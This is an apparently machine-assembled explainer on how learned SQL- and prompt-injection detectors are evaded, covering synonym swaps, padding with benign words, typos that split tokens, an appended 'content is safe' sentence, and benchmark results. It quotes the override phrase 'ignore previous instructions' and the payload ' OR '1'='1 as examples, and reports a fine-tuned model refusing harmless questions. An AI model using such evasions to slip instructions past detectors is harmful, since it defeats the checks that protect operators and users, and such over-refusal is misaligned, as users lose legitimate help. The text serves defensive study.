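# Adversarial attacks on learned injection detectors: why small changes to a text fool them

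## What is an injection detector, and what counts as fooling one?

An injection detector is a text classifier that screens untrusted text before it reaches a system that acts on it, usually a database or a large language model. It labels each input as injection or benign, and the application blocks the injections and forwards everything else. Injection here means input that a system should treat as data but executes or obeys as a command. The part of the input that carries the attack is the payload. Developers train most current detectors on labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Researchers have known since at least 2004 that such classifiers are vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker can often reword a malicious text, sometimes only slightly, so that the classifier labels it benign but it still carries out the attack.

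### Data that runs as a command

SQL is the language in which applications query databases. SQL injection becomes possible when an application builds a query by pasting whatever a user typed into a string. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explains it with a login form. The application searches its user table for a row that satisfies

`username='...' AND password='...'`

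and lets the visitor in if the database returns anything. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the password field. The opening quotation mark closes the string that the programmer had begun, so the rest of the text becomes part of the query. The condition now holds if the name and an empty password match, or if '1' equals '1'. Since '1' always equals '1', every row in the table qualifies, and the attacker gets in without a valid name or password.

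Prompt injection works the same way. Suppose an application sends a language model an instruction to summarise a report, followed by the report itself, and one line of the report tells the model to skip the summary and reply that the project is on schedule. If the model complies, it has followed a command that was part of the data. The attacker doesn't need any contact with the application and can instead plant the line in a document, web page or email that the model will later process. This is usually called indirect prompt injection.

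Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection has a known fix, the parameterised query. CS 161's *SQL Injection*, a chapter from a Berkeley security course, explains that the database compiles such a query before inserting the user's text, so the text is never treated as code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this, because a model receives one stream of tokens and predicts the next one, with no built-in line between instructions and data. A prompt injection detector therefore guards against a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, whereas a SQL injection detector mostly protects applications that nobody has fixed. It is hard to say how many of those applications remain. David C describes SQL injection as now rare in websites. IEEE's *Sql Injection*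 counts more than 14,000 entries for it in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, but these built up over many years, so the total is a poor guide to the present rate.

For databases, the detector usually sits inside a web application firewall, a filter in front of the web server. *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) divides these filters into rule-based ones, which match requests against patterns that experts wrote, and learned ones. For language models, the detector usually protects an agent, a model that calls tools such as email search or a calendar and acts on what they return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes detectors that screen every tool output before it reaches the agent, and calls them the easiest defence to deploy because they require no change to the agent or the model.

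### From text to verdict

Every learned detector turns text into numbers and uses them to compute a single score, which estimates how likely the text is to be an attack. If the score is at or above a threshold, the application blocks the text.

The simplest detector in Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, shows each step in the open. Its features are single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each feature gets a value that is high when the term is frequent in this input and rare in the training collection, a weighting known as TF-IDF. Logistic regression then multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ learned in training, adds the products to a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

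score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Terms that occur mostly in attacks get positive weights, and terms typical of harmless text get negative ones. Shire and Kim tuned the threshold on held-out data and got 0.518, so the filter would block an input that scored 0.52 and let through one that scored 0.51.

These feature-based models need someone to choose the features beforehand. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) replaced word counts with embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes from the whole prompt. They trained ordinary classifiers on these embeddings. Random forests, in which many decision trees vote, did best and logistic regression did worst. Recurrent and convolutional networks, which are common in research on SQL injection, learn their own features from the raw sequence.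 A recurrent network reads characters or tokens in order while keeping a running state. A convolutional network slides short filters along the text to detect local patterns.

Most of the fifteen prompt-injection detectors that Liu tested are BERT-type encoders. These networks split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a representation of each token that depends on all the others. Their makers pretrain them on large amounts of ordinary text, and detector developers then fine-tune them on labelled injections. The encoder outputs one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the attack class is the score. Encoders also have a length limit, between 512 and 2,048 tokens for the detectors in Liu's test, so developers have to split a longer document into pieces or cut off the end.

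A general-purpose language model can also detect injections by acting as a judge. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to push the assistant into actions beyond that request. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines a newer design, which attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to the internal layers of a language model instead of reading the text separately.

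Developers choose the threshold separately from the method of computing the score, and many leave it at 0.5. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) instead sets it at the 0.99 quantile of the scores that benign inputs receive, so about one benign input in a hundred scores at or above it. *PVDetector* (2026) has the same 1% target but calibrates on 100 benign queries, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring queries. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that worked best on held-out data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed about equally well. A score of 0.4 should therefore be interpreted relative to the threshold of the model that produced it, not as a 40% chance of an attack.

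### Two ways of being wrong

A detector can pass an attack or block something harmless. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it blocks. Shire and Kim ran their word-counting detector on 2,070 injections and 1,848 benign inputs at a threshold of 0.5. They report an FPR of 5.14% and an F1 of 0.9656 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked inputs that really were attacks), and from these two figures the counts follow:

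| | Detector blocks | Detector passes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,070 injections | about 2,021 | about 49 | FNR ≈ 2.4% |
| 1,848 benign inputs | about 95 | about 1,753 | FPR ≈ 5.1% |

These numbers are good for a test set that contains more attacks than benign inputs, but real traffic is mostly benign. Suppose an application receives 100,000 inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks. At the same rates, the detector would miss two or three attacks and block about 5,100 ordinary inputs. This is why the targets above are 1%, and even 1% may be too high for a busy service. A detector can rank attacks above benign inputs well and still be unfit to deploy, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separately evaluates ranking and whether any threshold gives usable decisions under a limit on false positives.

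Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but can greatly increase the FNR. An encoder named PIGuard gives a score of 1.00 to a tool output in Liu's test that reads only "Password updated." At the default threshold, PIGuard flags 29.5% of the benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Because a single flagged output can stop a task, it would halt 59.8% of the tasks. With the threshold high enough to bring the FPR down to 1%, PIGuard catches 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections, but on a different benchmark, also at 1% FPR, it catches 95.1%. An error rate therefore depends on the detector, the threshold and the inputs, and an FNR quoted without the threshold and inputs is nearly useless. The FPR also varies with the inputs. For Shire and Kim's detector, it rose from 5.1% to 40.9% on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. Blocking benign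 inputs because they superficially resemble attacks is called over-defence.

### Evasion as a constrained problem

A false negative needs no opponent, since any detector misses some attacks as they come. An evasion attack begins with an input that the detector catches. Write x for that input, f(x) for its score and t for the threshold, so that f(x) ≥ t. The attacker looks for another input x′ such that

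f(x′) < t, subject to x′ doing what x did.

Qu and colleagues give a version of this for SQL, in which the attacker minimises the detector's output over rewrites of x, while a second function, Sem, must return the same functionality and maliciousness for the rewrite as for the original. This constraint makes the problem hard. Without it, the attacker could submit harmless text, which any reasonable detector would pass but which would achieve nothing. A rewrite that satisfies the constraint is a function-preserving change. A successful one moves the payload across the decision boundary, which separates inputs that score below the threshold from those that score at or above it.

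Attacks on image recognition use a different constraint. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixel values and keeps its norm small, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for instance by allowing no pixel to change by more than a few levels of brightness. This practically guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing, because people cannot notice so slight a difference. In text, the size of an edit does not determine whether the attack still works. Changing the last character of `' OR '1'='1` from 1 to 2 is as small as an edit can be, but it makes the comparison false and the attack fails. If the attacker instead replaces the whole comparison with a longer statement that is also true, the database returns the same rows as before. There is also nothing halfway between one character and the next, so an attacker cannot take the tiny steps against the gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest)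 that the standard image attacks depend on.

The limit on changing an injection is that it must still work. In the literature, a "small" change may also mean few edits, counted in characters or words, or no change in meaning for a human reader. An attacker needs neither, though light edits are less likely to break the payload. Qu and colleagues note that attacks on ordinary text classifiers can use misspellings because people still understand the sentence. A database parser tolerates fewer such errors. Language models are closer to the human reader in this respect, and David C warns against filters that look for known phrases because an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways.

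A tester also has to check that the constraint holds. For SQL, the tester can run the original and the rewrite against the same database and compare the results, or permit only rewrites that the grammar of the language guarantees to be equivalent. The effect of a prompt injection, however, depends on the model that receives it, and the same words may work on one model and fail on another. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector passes it, whether or not any model would then follow the injected instructions. That is a fair way to study the detector alone, but it requires less than the formula does. An attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed, can use either definition.

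### What the attacker can observe

How an attacker searches for x′ depends on what they can learn about the detector. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker can send inputs and see the score of each. With label-only access, the attacker sees only whether each input was blocked or passed. Commercial web firewalls normally allow only label-only access, and according to Qu and colleagues, the attacker has to infer the verdict from the status code of the web server's reply. In the score-based and label-only settings, the attacker also has a query budget, which is the number of inputs they may submit while searching. The operator can limit this budget by charging for requests or locking out suspicious clients.

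These levels describe the attacker's situation more than the detector itself. The detectors in Liu's comparison can be downloaded, though a few require accepting a licence. An attacker who knows which one an application runs can study a copy with full white-box access, and lacks only the threshold that the operator chose. An attacker who doesn't know can develop the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

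Much of this framework comes from research on spam filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains from every message that gets through but is penalized for every changed word. Their spammer had complete knowledge of the filter, a naive Bayes model that adds up evidence word by word, and computed the lowest-penalty changes that would get each message through. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages in their original form, all 481 when the spammer could add up to twenty words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered complete knowledge unrealistic and gave the attacker only the filter's yes-or-no answers and one example message of each class. They proved that, against a linear filter that checks which words are present,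 this attacker can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The practical counterpart is the "good word" attack, in which the spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail. Padding suits spam because the reader skips the extra words and still sees the sales pitch. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. Using only public word lists and no queries to the filter, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum-entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. With about 62,000 queries, the number fell to 29 for naive Bayes, and with about 69,000 it fell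 to nine for maximum entropy. On unaltered mail, the maximum-entropy filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate.

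## Why can a few changed characters or words reverse the verdict?

A detector's score depends on features of the text, but the database or language model it protects responds to the command the text expresses. A rewrite can change those features a great deal without changing the command.

### A detector with three words

Take a logistic detector like the word-counting one described above and reduce it to three words. The feature for each word is 1 if the word occurs in the input and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that training gave "ignore" a weight of 2.2, "previous" 1.1 and "instructions" 1.7, and that the constant b is −3.0. For an input with all three words the sum is

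2.2 + 1.1 + 1.7 − 3.0 = 2.0,

and the logistic function turns this into a score of 0.88. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector blocks the input. Now the attacker replaces "ignore" with a rare synonym. Few training examples contained that word, so its weight is only 0.1, and the sum becomes

0.1 + 1.1 + 1.7 − 3.0 = −0.1.

The score is now 0.475 and the input passes. A language model that knows the synonym still receives the same order.

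The score falls below 0.5 when the sum falls below zero, so the attacker had to lower the sum by more than 2.0, and this swap lowered it by 2.1. The result depends on which word is replaced. Replacing "previous" with a synonym of the same weight would leave the score at 0.73, and replacing "instructions" would leave it at 0.60, so the detector would block both versions.

Adding words can have the same effect as replacing them. Suppose "quarterly", "invoice" and "regards" each have a weight of −0.7 because they occurred mostly in harmless office mail. Appending all three lowers the sum by 2.1 and brings the score to 0.475 again, with the attack phrase unchanged. The good word attack on spam filters works the same way. If the detector uses relative frequencies, even words with zero weight can lower the score. Suppose it divides each word's count by the length of the input, and its weights are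 three times as large, so that the original three-word attack still scores 0.88. Adding three neutral words then halves the attack words' contribution from 5.0 to 2.5, and the score drops to 0.38.

Neural detectors don't add up fixed weights, because their representation of a word depends on the words around it, but they may still behave much like the toy model. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) compared hate speech classifiers ranging from logistic regression to recurrent networks. The simple and complex models did about equally well when trained and tested on the same data, and the team inferred that even the recurrent networks had learned little more than short sequences of words or characters. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for that, but typos, changed word boundaries and added innocuous words also fooled all of the models, though to different extents.

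### Features that go with the label

Training adjusts a detector until its outputs match the labels of the training examples. The procedure cannot distinguish between a feature that makes a text an attack and one that merely tends to accompany attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put this as a condition on the data. Let z be the label of a text x, and φ(x) a surface feature such as the presence of a certain word. If

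I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where I is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity tells about the other), a model can reduce its training error by relying on φ alone. Taken literally, the inequality cannot hold when the labels record intent correctly, since no feature can then tell more about the label than intent does. It is better understood as a claim about what a model can easily extract. A word is easy to spot and an intention isn't, and the usual training data make the word very informative, because explicit orders to override earlier instructions dominate the attack examples.

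A text's position in the prompt can also be such a feature. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model Llama-3 fine-tuned with StruQ, a method for making the model itself disregard injected instructions. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. The fine-tuned model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, whereas the original model refused the second 4% of the time. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes late in a prompt as an attack.

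A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. Six of the datasets contain only malicious texts and five only benign ones, so recognising a dataset's formatting is often enough to get the label right. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign text. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. For three other language models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

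To find out what the classifier relied on, Fomin decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a large number of features, few of which are active at a time. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out a single dataset reduced its weight by at least half. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. Other cut-offs give figures from 14% to 56%. Deleting the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. This redundancy also hinders attackers, because removing one cue achieves little if several others remain.

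### Changed characters become different tokens

An encoder receives numbers rather than letters. Its tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number, and the network looks up a learned vector for that number. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes the common methods. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols. WordPiece, the tokenizer of BERT, covers frequent words and breaks rare ones into smaller pieces. A unigram tokenizer chooses the most probable split under a simple statistical model of the pieces. With all of these methods, a common word usually has its own token. One wrong letter turns the word into a string that isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces whose vectors the network learned from other words.

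*Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "nature" misspelled as "natuee". WordPiece repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains of the word, so it splits "natuee" into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. "nat" is in the vocabulary because it is a word itself, with a meaning unrelated to "nature".

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) measured how typos affect a BERT model that labels sentences as positive or negative. One typo in a random word reduced its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%. When they used the model's gradients to choose the word that affected its error most, one typo reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while a typo in the word with the smallest gradient left it at 91.7%. In one sentence, the decisive typo changed "inspire" to "inspird", which WordPiece splits into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd".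 Inserting a letter did less harm than hitting a neighbouring key, because an insertion often leaves most of the familiar pieces intact. For example, "robustnesss" still begins with "robust" and "##ness". A survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), also reports experiments in which misspellings hurt BERT significantly more than adding or removing whole words.

Other ways of splitting text do not remove the problem. *Noisy Text Data* replaced WordPiece with whole words and with short character sequences, and BERT did even worse on misspelled text, though the test was hardly fair because BERT had learned its vectors with WordPiece. In hate speech detection, Gröndahl and colleagues found character-based models more resistant to attack than word-based ones, which have the particular weakness of replacing every unknown word with the same placeholder. One network in that study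 correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, while four others managed 40% at best. Over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from that network's vocabulary, and it associated the placeholder with harmless text. In the toy detector, a misspelled "ignore" would have no weight, and the score would be 0.45.

These experiments on sentiment and hate speech show how a typo can cause a classifier to make mistakes. An injection detector trained on misspelled attacks may handle typos better, so their effect on injection detectors needs to be measured separately.

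### When detector and target parse the text differently

A misspelling that confuses the detector helps an attacker only if the target still understands it. Such mismatches between a monitor and its target are older than learned detectors. In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham argued that a monitor that passively watches network traffic often lacks the information needed to predict how the receiving computer will handle it. For example, an attacker can send a message in fragments, which the receiver reassembles. A monitor that doesn't reassemble them never processes the complete attack. None of the four commercial monitoring systems they tested reassembled fragments correctly.

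Web application firewalls have the same problem. *WAFFLED* (2025) studies requests that the firewall parses differently from the application behind it, for instance because they use nested data or an uncommon content type. A learned SQL injection detector adds its own discrepancies. Databases ignore keyword case, so `OR` and `or` are the same operator, but a detector that does not lowercase its input may represent them with two unrelated vectors.

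In front of a language model, the detector is often much smaller than the model it protects. Experiments by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, suggest how much disorder the larger model can tolerate. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary would allow many other splits. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models texts with randomly chosen splits of a kind that the models had never met in training, and compared the results on 20 benchmarks with normal performance:

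| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text under the same conditions, so the tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning. A target model may well follow an instruction even if the detector's tokenizer has broken it into unfamiliar pieces. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment changed the splits without changing any characters, which an attacker who can only submit text cannot do. The benchmarks also test question answering and arithmetic, not obedience to injected commands.

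Detectors also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that some harmful prompts will look innocent to any filter with less computing power than the model it protects. The proof assumes there is a function that the model can compute and the filter can't. The function's output serves as a key to encrypt the instruction, so the filter can't tell the result from random data. This rules out a perfect lightweight detector, but it doesn't show how often real detectors fail.

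### Wording and context in three released detectors

What the score follows in an actual prompt-injection detector is an empirical question, and Md Anas Biswas, a researcher at the University of Portsmouth, tested it in *Confidently Wrong*. The experiment varied two things. The injected instruction was either harmful in its wording, as with scams and misinformation, or harmless, as with an order to translate the output or encode it. And it either stood alone or was part of an ordinary document. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. These are their mean scores:

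| Detector | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

In five of the six comparisons, an order to the model scores lower inside an email or a table than on its own. In the sixth, the score rises only from 0.001 to 0.005. A detector that recognised injections should score the order higher in an email or a table, because it is out of place there.

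Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and not to the structure of an injection. That describes the larger Prompt-Guard-2 well. It describes the smaller one less well, since standalone instructions scored nearly the same whether their wording was harmful or harmless. It doesn't fit ProtectAI-v2, which scored standalone instructions more than twice as high with harmless wording as with harmful wording. Placing the instruction in a document had a larger effect on ProtectAI-v2, cutting the score for harmless wording to about a seventh.

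Mean scores are also a poor guide to verdicts. Biswas set very low thresholds, 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas calls the mean scores for embedded harmless wording, 0.070 and 0.005, near zero, but they are above these thresholds. However, a few high scores can raise a mean while most inputs pass, and both detectors missed 69% of such injections in the main part of the study.

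Embedded instructions may score lower simply because they come with more text. To test this, Biswas surrounded harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent benign document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's mean score was 0.007 with the coherent document and 0.600 with the padding. Prompt-Guard-2's scores stayed near zero throughout. So length does not explain ProtectAI-v2's low scores, and neither does simple averaging as in the toy detector, because padding would then have diluted the instructions too. Biswas attributes the drop to the coherence of the surrounding text, but the padding itself may also raise the score. Scoring the padding and the documents without any instructions would help decide between these explanations.

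In a related test, the same change moved the scores of two kinds of detector in opposite directions. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and appended a sentence telling the classifier that the content was safe. The mean score from a language model acting as judge fell from 0.049 to 0.017, as if the assurance had partly worked. The encoders' scores rose from 0.029 to 0.353 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and from 0.176 to 0.666 for ProtectAI-v2, so the trick would have worked against an attacker trying to evade them. Their scores presumably rose because the sentence used the commanding vocabulary of the attacks in their training data.

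Biswas planned these experiments after seeing the main results, labels them exploratory and asks for replication. An automated rewriter that Biswas built on the same idea got more attacks past two of the detectors, which gives the idea some support. But the experiments cover only three models from two vendors, two of the models are different sizes of the same design, and the injections all come from one benchmark. A detector trained on instructions hidden in documents might behave quite differently.

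### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Words that raise the score of an attack should also raise the score of harmless text. The question "Can I ignore the washing instructions?" contains two of the toy detector's three words, so it scores 0.71 and the detector blocks it.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words, meaning words typical of injections. They ranked words by frequency separately in a collection of injections and a collection of benign prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and a manual review confirmed that the sentences were safe. The set has 339 prompts, divided equally among those with one,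 two and three trigger words.

Li and Liu report accuracies, from which these rates follow. The attacks come from two benchmarks, PINT and BIPIA.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts blocked | NotInject prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard (first version) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
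| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The column before NotInject provides the baseline for comparison. Deepset, Fmops and the first Prompt-Guard already block about two thirds or more of ordinary prompts, so trigger words cannot be their main problem. The effect of trigger words is clear in ProtectAI-v2, which blocked 24% of the prompts with one trigger word and 54% of those with three. LlamaGuard3, a general safety classifier, blocked one of the 339 NotInject prompts, but it also let most attacks through.

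More attack data can strengthen the association. Li and Liu trained a detector, then added injections to its training data in formats that the data had barely covered, such as tables and log files. The detector then caught 76.0% of attacks instead of 70.2%, but it blocked 35.7% of NotInject instead of 24.8%. To find the words responsible, they gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so every flagged token revealed a bias.

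Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts that contain three of them. The share of these prompts that was blocked fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI-v2, from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt-Guard-2, and from 58.5% to 47.7% for LakeraGuard, a commercial service. For Deepset it hardly changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. Trigger words account for most of Prompt-Guard-2's false alarms on these prompts, over half of ProtectAI-v2's, and almost none of Deepset's. LakeraGuard's 58.5% is odd because Li and Liu had found that it blocked only 20% of the same prompts. The vendor may have changed the service between the two tests, and results for a hosted detector can go out of date without notice.

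Over-defence on a trigger word doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker can evade the detector by avoiding that word. A harmless prompt has nothing suspicious left without it, but an attack still contains the rest of the payload, and other cues may keep its score above the threshold. A detector without over-defence may still be easy to evade. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several general safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite blocked 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma blocked none. These rates are far below most of the 2024 rates, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a classifier that passed every input would also get a perfect score.

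## What is a decision boundary when the input is text?

The decision boundary for text needs a different definition from the one for images. We can picture an image boundary as a surface because one image can turn into another through steps too small to see, but text has no such steps.

### A boundary made of edges

Think of every possible text as a node in a graph, and join two nodes with an edge whenever a single allowed edit turns one text into the other. The distance between two texts is then the smallest number of edits that leads from one to the other. The decision boundary is the set of edges whose two ends get different verdicts. With E for the set of all edges, f for the score and t for the threshold,

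boundary = {(u, v) in E : f(u) ≥ t and f(v) < t}.

Take the toy detector with three words, and suppose the attacker may replace each of them with a rare synonym that has a weight of 0.1. That gives eight versions of the same command:

| Words replaced | Sum | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.88 | blocked |
| "previous" | 1.0 | 0.73 | blocked |
| "instructions" | 0.4 | 0.60 | blocked |
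| "ignore" | −0.1 | 0.475 | passed |
| "previous", "instructions" | −0.6 | 0.35 | passed |
| "ignore", "previous" | −1.1 | 0.25 | passed |
| "ignore", "instructions" | −1.7 | 0.15 | passed |
| all three | −2.7 | 0.06 | passed |

The eight versions are the corners of a cube, and each of its twelve edges is one replacement. Five of the edges join a blocked version to a passed one. If the attacker replaces "previous" first, the detector still blocks the text, but it passes the text after either of the two remaining replacements.

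A text's distance from the boundary depends on which edits the graph allows. If the attacker may also change single characters, the graph gains many edges, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them. The detector still classifies every text the same way. Some sets of changes must count as one edit. For example, renaming a table alias in only one place breaks an SQL query, but renaming it everywhere doesn't, so a graph of function-preserving edits needs a single edge for the whole renaming.

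The same graph can also be divided into texts whose payload works and texts whose payload doesn't. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) explains that a trained classifier approximates the division a human annotator would make, and that adversarial examples lie where the two disagree. For an injection, the division depends on how the database or language model responds to the text, rather than on an annotator's judgment.

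### Why a gradient may lead to no text

With white-box access, an attacker can compute how a neural detector's score would change if the token vectors moved slightly, but it is hard to turn the moved vectors back into words. Suppose that "ignore" has the vector (2.0, 1.0), "overlook" has (0.5, 2.5) and "invoice" has (0.4, 0.2), and that the score rises with the first number and doesn't depend on the second. The gradient then tells the attacker to lower only the first number. A step from "ignore" to (1.5, 1.0) lowers the score, but no word has that vector, and the nearest one is still "ignore". A longer step to (0.2, 1.0) is nearest to "invoice", which destroys the command. "Overlook" would lower the score and keep the command, but it isn't on the line the attacker is following. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens in hundreds of dimensions, and almost every point between them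 belongs to no token.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give this difficulty a general form. They call the collection of real objects, such as programs or texts, the problem space, and the collection of their numerical descriptions the feature space. A function φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker can often compute the change δ* to x that would fool the classifier best, but then needs an object whose features are exactly x + δ*, and there may be none. What the attacker can do is apply a sequence of real edits T, which gives

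φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change only because the object has to remain valid. If an attacker adds a word to an email because that word has a negative weight in the detector, the sentence may need three more words to make sense, and those words have weights too. Side effects follow no particular direction, so they can help or hurt the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T. The attacker must be able to make the edits, the edits must preserve the object's semantics, the result must look plausible to a person, and it must survive preprocessing. The importance of each constraint depends on the target. Plausibility matters little for a web request, which a person may never read. If a detector lowercases its input, changes of case don't survive preprocessing.

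They also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the corresponding constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features in a real object. Images meet that condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but text doesn't. Fooling a detector with altered embeddings therefore doesn't show that any text would fool it. But a proof that no permitted change of the embeddings fools the detector would also show that no corresponding text does.

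The directions are also specific to one embedding. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attacked text classifiers at the level of word vectors and found that the altered samples worked well only against models whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions as the original target's.

### Good on average, bad in the worst case

A detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches, is an average over a test set, but an attacker doesn't draw at random from that set. Suppose a payload has 12 places that the attacker can rewrite, each with 4 equivalent forms, and that every combination works. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 versions. A detector with 99.9% recall on these versions misses about 16,800 of them, and the attacker needs only one.

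How hard it is to find a miss depends on where the misses lie. Each version has 12 × 3 = 36 others within one edit, 630 within two and 6,570 within three. If the misses were scattered independently, the chance of at least one miss would be 3.5% within one edit, 47% within two and over 99% within three, so almost every version could get through with three edits or fewer.

Real misses cluster because a detector misses related texts for the same reasons. Suppose it misses exactly those versions in which five particular places each contain one particular form. Then it misses 4⁷ = 16,384 versions, again about 0.1%. A version that has none of the five forms is five edits from the nearest miss, and a local search may find nothing. But any version that gets through has 21 neighbours that also get through, so the attacker can vary it almost freely. An attacker who submits random versions needs about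 a thousand attempts on average, whether or not the misses cluster.

Misses can also cluster by payload. Across a thousand payloads, a detector that misses a few versions of each can have the same recall as one that misses every version of a single payload and catches all versions of the others. Every attacker can get past the first detector, but only an attacker who wants that one payload can get past the second.

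Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, measured the gap between random and chosen edits. They trained several classifiers on spam, Yelp reviews and fake news, then replaced around 10% of the words in each test text. One set of replacements was random. For the other, a search tried single replacements and kept the ones that most favoured the wrong label. The altered text had to stay close to the original in its average word vector and in the probability that a language model gave it. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

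| Task and model | Original text | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, naive Bayes | 97.1% | 97.7% | 15.1% |
| Spam, recurrent network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Spam, word-based convolutional network | 99.7% | 99.6% | 64.5% |
| Yelp, recurrent network | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Fake news, word-based convolutional network | 96.0% | 93.3% | 79.6% |
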